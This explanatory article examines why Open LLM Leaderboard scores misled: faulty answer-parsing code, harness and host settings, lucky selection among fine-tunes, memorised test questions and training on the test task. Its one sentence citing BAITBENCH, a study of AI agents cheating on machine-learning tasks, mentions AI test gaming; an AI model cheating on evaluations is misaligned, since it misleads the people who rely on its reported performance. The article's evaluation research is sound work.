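The maintainers found the DROP fault by comparing a new test with older ones. They could have found the GSM8K fault the same way, since a model that solves competition problems should not score 0 on grade-school maths. A mismatch like this is only a reason to read the model's answers, because the model may really be weak at the task. SandInTheDunes quoted a Reddit user who had read Qwen2.5's answers and found correct ones marked as invalid, five months before Hugging Face replaced the code.

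A near-zero score from a strong model is also a reason to check the scoring code. EleutherAI's *Releases*, a list of changes to the harness, reports new prompts and code for reading answers that raised the score of Microsoft's Orca 2 from 0% to 42% on one form of BBH.

But these checks work best for famous models. Users could compare the leaderboard's scores for LLaMA and Qwen with published ones. If an unknown developer's fine-tune scored 5% on maths, most people would have assumed it was bad at maths. Smaller errors are also easy to miss. Llama 3's 85.8% on GSM8K looked plausible, although the colon had lowered it by five points.

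Counting unfinished answers helps expose testing faults because it doesn't require knowing what a model should score. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) ran Qwen3-8B on GSM8K with different limits on answer length. The model scored 51.6% with a 256-token limit, which cut off 59% of its answers, and 93.2% with a 1,024-token limit, which cut off 0.2%. Counting answers that ended at a colon would also have exposed the leaderboard's GSM8K fault.

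### Whether the same code is fair to every model

When ArkaAbacus complained about the colon, a maintainer replied that the frozen setup helped models on some tasks and hurt them on others, so the overall ranking "should be fair". That would be true only if each model's gains and losses roughly cancelled out, and the re-scoring of MATH Lvl 5 suggests that they often didn't. Models from one family tend to write their answers in the same style, and fine-tunes often keep that style, so one fault in the shared scoring code can put a whole family at a disadvantage to models that answer differently.

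Verma tested models on MMLU with a chat template and compared scores from written answers with scores from the probabilities of the answer letters. The gap varied by model family, from 1.6 points for Mistral-7B to 12.6 for Llama-3.1-8B and 56.0 for Qwen3-14B. Qwen got only 21% with letter probabilities, which is worse than guessing, because the code checked for the letter in the wrong place. In three setups that suited the model, Qwen's scores were within two points of each other. A leaderboard that used the faulty setup for all three models would have ranked Qwen far too low.

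The choice of scoring code can also change conclusions about training. In *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026) gave models 20 attempts at each maths problem and counted the problem as solved if any attempt was correct. Qwen3-14B's chat version scored 10.8 points below its base model with a standard grader, but the gap was only 0.8 points with Math-Verify.

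In 2026, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the puzzle-game benchmark ARC-AGI-3, faced a dispute over its shared test setup, which discarded a model's private reasoning after every move. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the company kept the reasoning and summarised old moves instead of deleting them. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize defended its standard setup as the fair way to compare models.

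OpenAI was testing its own model, but ARC Prize later found a large effect too. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the newer model scored 62.7% with the standard program and 98.6% with one that used OpenAI's features, at the same reasoning setting. ARC Prize now publishes and labels both kinds of score. The standard score compares models under identical conditions, and the other measures what a model can do with the tools its developer built for it. The Open LLM Leaderboard had only one column for each test, so readers couldn't make this distinction.

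### Evaluation programs in 2025 and 2026

Scores still depend on the program, but the size of the effect varies with the test. In a 2025 article on benchmarking, the research group Epoch AI compared four programs for GPQA Diamond, a hard subset of GPQA. Each program used a different prompt. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and the amount of randomness in the model's answers, the average scores of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss ranged from 74% to 80%. The test has only 198 questions, so that difference could have been chance. Developers' own scores also agreed with independent ones. For recent reasoning models on a simple question-and-answer test, the prompt matters less than it used to.

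The code that reads the answers can still change scores a great deal. Verma scored one saved set of Qwen3-8B's GSM8K answers with three plausible rules for finding the final number and got 54.6%, 87.9% and 90.4%. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity tests, found a test that mistakenly raised scores by leaving unreadable answers out of the total instead of marking them wrong. Counting them as the worst possible answers lowered scores by up to 85.4 points.

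The software that runs a model also affects its score. By default, Ollama, a popular program for running open-weight models, discourages a model from repeating itself. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) found that turning this setting off raised a small DeepSeek model's GSM8K score by 11.67 points. Epoch AI found that the company hosting the model was the largest source of variation in scores for open-weight models. Some hosts returned empty or incomplete answers.

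Scores on tests of agents also depend on the separate program that gives the model its tools and manages its work. Epoch AI reported that changing this program moved scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking.

Some evidence suggests that rankings hold up better than scores. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared its own results with HELM's on 14 benchmarks. On ten, the two sets of results mostly ranked the models in a similar order, with an average correlation of 0.74, where 1 means the same order. On the other four, where models often failed to follow the answer format, the average was only 0.25. The comparison covered just three models, so it is weak evidence about a leaderboard with thousands.

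*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) proposed a common file format for recording results together with the settings that produced them. Its first example of why this is needed is LLaMA-65B's two MMLU scores from 2023, both of which are in the paper's database. The database covers more than 22,000 models and 31 reporting formats, but most records lack basic details. For example, 98% of the rows omit the service or software that ran the model.

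The team also re-ran three models on 14 HELM benchmarks and compared the results question by question. On one reasoning test, the model Pythia had scored zero in HELM's official records because its answers were empty. In the new run, it produced answers and scored low, but above zero. The team could find the error because the answers had been saved, but without a full record of the settings, it can't always find the cause of such a difference.

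## Whether a high rank meant a better model

Even a test scored without error only shows how a model did on that test. A developer could raise a model's score in three ways without making it better at much else. They could train it on the test questions, so that it recalled answers instead of working them out. They could train it on other questions of the same type, which would teach it the test's format and routines. Or they could submit many versions and keep the one that happened to score best.

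### How luck can lift a model

Suppose a developer submits 50 fine-tunes of one model to a test of 1,000 questions. All 50 give the same answers to 800 of the questions and get 500 of those right. On each of the other 200, each fine-tune independently has a 50% chance of being right. The fine-tunes are therefore equally good, each with an expected score of 600 out of 1,000, or 60%.

The number of correct answers still varies by luck, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 7 questions. The best of 50 results is typically about 2.25 standard deviations above the average, so the winner gets about 616 right, or 61.6%. On 1,000 new questions, its expected score would still be 60%.

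Averaging six benchmarks reduces this effect. If all six tests worked like the one above, the luckiest of the 50 averages would be only about 0.65 points too high. But version 2 ended with about 4,580 rows, and the best average was about 52. If the averages had been spread evenly below that score, an extra 0.65 points would have moved a model up more than 50 places.

Luck can also build up from one model to the next. Hugging Face found highly ranked models produced by more than 20 successive rounds of fine-tuning or merging. A new model inherits much of its parents' behaviour and then faces the same questions, so it can keep their lucky answers and add some of its own. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a study of how AI agents cheat on machine-learning tasks, lists repeated use of the same test as a form of contamination, because developers learn about the test from their scores. It is unknown how many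 places anyone gained this way on the leaderboard. A higher-scoring variant may also really be better, and only new questions can show whether it is.

### Memorised questions

Contamination didn't require a dishonest developer. Someone who picked a popular fine-tuning dataset could train on GSM8K or TruthfulQA material without knowing it.

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, measured how much this mattered for GSM8K. The team, from the data company Scale AI, hired people to write 1,205 new problems in the same style, without help from a language model. They then checked that the new problems were no harder than the originals. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 new problems, compared with 4.1 originals. Other annotators, shown one new problem among four originals, picked it out 22% of the time,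 against 20% for guessing. Two models that predated GSM8K also did about equally well on both sets.

The team tested models much as the leaderboard did, using a modified copy of the harness and five solved examples. Some models did clearly worse on the new problems.

| Model | GSM8K | New problems |
|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7% | 35.7% |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL | 82.6% | 75.4% |
| Phi-2 | 56.6% | 50.4% |
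| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 75.2% | 69.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (closed) | 76.0% | 75.0% |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 91.4% | 90.0% |
| GPT-4o (closed) | 93.1% | 92.9% |

On GSM8K, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored almost as high as GPT-3.5 Turbo, but on the new problems it was six points behind. But the size of such gaps depends on the prompt. With a different set of solved examples, the same two models were less than a point apart on the new problems. Changing the prompt also raised one DeepSeek maths model's GSM8K score from 19% to 76%, a far larger effect than any the team attributed to contamination.

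The team also tested several lesser-known models from near the top of the leaderboard, and reported that many did substantially worse on the new problems. They concluded that these models were mainly gaming GSM8K. The paper's results table doesn't mark which models these were, so readers can't check how far their scores fell. The largest drop in the table is eight points, which would change an average of six benchmarks by about 1.3 points. That is enough to move a model many places in a crowded ranking, but not enough to make a bad model look good. Phi-2 still solved half of the new problems, nearly as many as Llama-2-70B, a model more than 25 times its size.

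Memorisation explained only part of the drops. The team measured the probability each model gave to the text of the GSM8K test questions, since a model usually gives higher probabilities to text from its training data. Models that gave the questions higher probabilities tended to have larger drops, but there were clear exceptions. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest drops although it gave the questions fairly low probabilities. The Llemma models did about as well on new problems as on GSM8K, even though their developers had found a few GSM8K questions in the training data.

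MATH, the source of version 2's maths test, had leaked too. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH, and let them continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of the problem word for word in 54.6% of cases and answered 53.6% of the unfinished problems correctly. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. A model can't work out the answer to a question it hasn't fully read, so memory is the natural explanation. On a set of problems newer than the model, Qwen completed none word for word.

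This is strong evidence about the benchmark, but the team did not examine leaderboard scores or test the Level 5 problems separately. After further training on newly generated arithmetic problems, Qwen improved more than Llama did, and the team judged it the stronger of the two at maths. Qwen's scores on MATH Lvl 5 may have been distorted in both directions. The faulty scoring code rejected many correct answers until February 2025, and Qwen may have recalled some correct answers from memory.

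### Practice for the type of test

Developers can also improve a model's benchmark score without training it on the benchmark's questions. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) calls this "training on the test task". For example, some developers add question-and-answer data to a base model's general training text, and others choose the mixture of training data that gives the best benchmark scores. The researchers don't regard this as cheating, but they showed that it affects comparisons between models.

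They tested 56 base models with the harness, using the leaderboard's settings, and compared models trained before and after November 2023. Newer models often have more computing power behind them, so the team fitted a formula that separates the two effects:

score = r + α × max(0, log C − c) + θ × N

Here r is the score from guessing, C is the computing power used in training, and c is the level of computing power below which models only guess. Above c, α is the rate at which scores rise with computing power. N is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one, so θ is the newer models' lead at equal computing power. This lead was about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

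The team then trained every model on the same data for each test and tested it again. They used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 maths examples for GSM8K. The older models improved far more than the newer ones, and the newer models' lead disappeared on both tests. The 56 models moved an average of 7.7 places in the GSM8K ranking, and up to 21. In the MMLU ranking, they moved an average of 4.8 places, and up to 16.

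Another experiment suggests that the newer models had learned how to take multiple-choice tests. On ARC and HellaSwag, where the leaderboard compared the probabilities of full answers, newer models had no significant lead over older ones. When the team rewrote these tests with lettered options, as in MMLU, the newer models led by a wide margin. When the team scored MMLU by full answers instead, the newer models lost their lead. If they had simply memorised MMLU or known more facts, changing the format should not have had such a large effect.

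These results cover the kind of base models that the leaderboard ranked, although the team ran the tests itself. They weaken the common advice to ignore fine-tunes and trust the ranking of base models. Fine-tuning a base model gives it practice anyway, which can cancel its lead. The lead may be worth having for someone who wants to use the model as it is, if their tasks resemble the test.

The remedy requires a lot of computing for a public ranking. Fine-tuning the 56 models took about 10,000 hours of computing on Nvidia H100 chips, while testing them took about 400. The remedy also requires suitable practice data for every benchmark.

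### Flags, restricted questions and new tests

The leaderboard's main defence against contamination was its users. They could read each model's answers and report suspicious results, and in 2023 some plotted MMLU scores against model size to find models that did too well. According to Hugging Face's documentation, "Flagged" in a model's name meant that the community had reported the model and that readers should probably ignore it. A link led to the discussion.

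A model's published answers are good evidence of a scoring fault but weaker evidence of contamination, because a correct solution looks much the same whether the model worked it out or remembered it. The training data was often secret, and an unusually high score for a model's size can come from cheating or from good work. The documentation doesn't give the amount of evidence needed to flag a model, so a flag is best read as a warning that started a discussion. Small gains from contamination were also unlikely to stand out, and a merged model could inherit contamination from a parent model without its maker knowing.

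Hugging Face had little staff time for the problem. While version 1 was running, TNTOutburst asked in *Any updates on redesigning the leaderboard?* what had become of earlier proposals. Clémentine Fourrier replied that the team was "stretched quite thin" and had put its discussions of contamination on hold to finish another project. The team was adding labels for merges and wanted to hire an intern. Labels help users exclude merges from searches, but they don't indicate whether a particular merge is good. In version 2, voting and the hand-picked priority list made it harder to get many obscure variants tested, but neither checked a model's training data.

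Version 2 also used benchmarks that models were less likely to have seen, such as GPQA, whose questions are restricted, and MuSR, which was new. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested the same base models on five of version 2's six benchmarks, leaving out IFEval because it is meant for chat models. Newer models led on all five at equal computing power. Once the models had been given the same practice as before, the lead disappeared on GPQA and MuSR. Keeping questions secret can stop a model from memorising them, but developers can still train for the format. The lead shrank by 40% on BBH, where it was no longer statistically significant, and by 19% on MMLU-Pro and 33% on MATH Lvl 5, where it remained significant. The practice questions resembled MMLU-Pro and MATH Lvl 5 less closely, which may explain part of the remaining lead.

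Zhang and colleagues kept their new problems private and promised to release them by June 2025, or earlier if three unrelated open models reached 95%. The leaderboard could not easily have kept its questions private, because it published each model's results question by question so that others could check them. When a host hides the questions, users have to trust its scoring code. The faults in GSM8K and MATH Lvl 5 were found partly because outsiders could read the answers.

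Another option is to compare a model's scores on two public tests of the same skill. *ConStat* (2024), a method for detecting contamination, pairs GSM8K with another maths benchmark, MathQA, and uses 20 models from established developers as a reference. A model that does much better on GSM8K than expected from its MathQA score is worth checking for contamination. This takes far less work than writing new questions or fine-tuning every model.

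### Why models changed places in version 2

*Challenging Human-Level Models*, an article on the new version of the leaderboard, reported that some models moved up or down by as many as 59 places when Hugging Face changed the tests in June 2024. A fall did not necessarily mean that a model's developers had cheated on the old tests. Five of the old top ten kept fairly stable positions, including the two new leaders, Qwen2-72B-Instruct, which scored 43.02, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which scored 36.67.

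A model could fall in rank for innocent reasons, because Hugging Face had changed so much at once. The new benchmarks tested other skills, such as following instructions, which favoured chat models. Normalising the scores changed how much each test counted towards the average. Chat templates changed the prompts, and new scoring code fixed some faults and introduced others. Where many models had nearly equal averages, a small change in score could also cause a large change in rank.

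These causes are hard to separate in the maths results. Hugging Face found that some models with high GSM8K scores got almost nothing on MATH Lvl 5. These models may have memorised GSM8K, been good only at easy maths, or written correct answers in a form that the new scoring code rejected. The 01.AI models that the old GSM8K scoring had marked down did better on MATH Lvl 5.

Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 4.92 on GPQA, while its base model scored 19.67. Hugging Face wondered whether chat training had damaged the model's expert knowledge. The prompt format could also have been responsible, since the test gave the model no chance to reason in writing. Because a score gap can have several causes, a tester who wants to show contamination has to change the questions while keeping the skill, difficulty, format and scoring the same, as Zhang and colleagues tried to do.

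### The dispute of 2023

The research firm SemiAnalysis had raised many of these problems in 2023 and called the resulting models useless. In a later podcast interview that Interconnects quotes, it complained that people were fine-tuning on TruthfulQA's answers and then announcing that they had matched GPT-4. It wanted Hugging Face to "either take down the leaderboards or significantly raise the bar".

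Nathan Lambert, the former contributor who wrote the reply in Interconnects, admitted some bias but argued that the leaderboard helped people discover unknown models and check developers' own figures, since closed companies were known to improve their scores with special prompts. Lambert blamed companies for treating a narrow win as proof that their model was the best, and thought that practical users would mostly look for base models to fine-tune themselves. Lambert would have compared the leaderboard with Chatbot Arena to get an overall picture.

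SemiAnalysis was right about the tests. The following June, Hugging Face named TruthfulQA as one of the two most contaminated benchmarks and made its tests harder, much as the firm had demanded. But "useless" was too strong, because even the models whose scores dropped most could solve many new maths problems, and several of the old leaders did well on harder tests.

Lambert's argument that the leaderboard provided an independent check is stronger than the argument that it helped people discover new models. Users could compare a famous model's score with the developer's figures and with many people's experience. They often had little except the rank to judge an unknown model near the top, and these were the models in which Zhang and colleagues saw signs of gaming. The leaderboard was still useful for making a shortlist, as long as users then tried the models on their own tasks.

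### A record of progress

The leaderboard shows general trends more reliably than it shows which of two closely ranked models is better. In a review of 7,400 models from version 1, Hugging Face saw a move towards smaller models that scored higher. In version 2, the best average score rose from 43 at launch to about 52.

Part of this progress came from training for the tests. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues corrected for it, the improvement since November 2023 in the best scores at each level of computing power shrank to about a sixth of its apparent size. The gains of small models hold up better. Llama 3 8B nearly matched Llama 2 70B after both received the same training for the tests. Meta had used similar amounts of computing power to train the two originally, because it trained the smaller model on much more text. But a model with about a ninth of the parameters takes much less computing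 power to run, which matters to people using it on their own machines.

Researchers also used the scores to study how benchmarks relate to one another. For *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) collected results for 77 base models from 21 families, taken from the leaderboard where possible. One underlying measure, close to a weighted average of all the tests, explained nearly 80% of the variation in scores, and three together explained about 97%. Within a family, the main measure rose steadily with the logarithm of training compute. The team could then predict GPT-4's performance on agent tasks from the results of weaker models.

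This supports the idea that an average over several benchmarks measures something broader than skill at each one. But the main measure may include skill at taking tests. Ruan and colleagues argue that model families differ only in how efficiently they turn computing power into ability. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues reply that practice for the tests may be the main source of that efficiency. Ruan and colleagues also drew their main results from base models, so their study gives less support to the ranking of the many fine-tunes and merges.

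The leaderboard left out much of what people now want from a model. Its tests were in English and each question called for a single response, so they did not measure how well a model handled other languages, used tools or completed a long task. Hugging Face did not test closed commercial models, so the leaderboard also could not show how far behind them open-weight models were.
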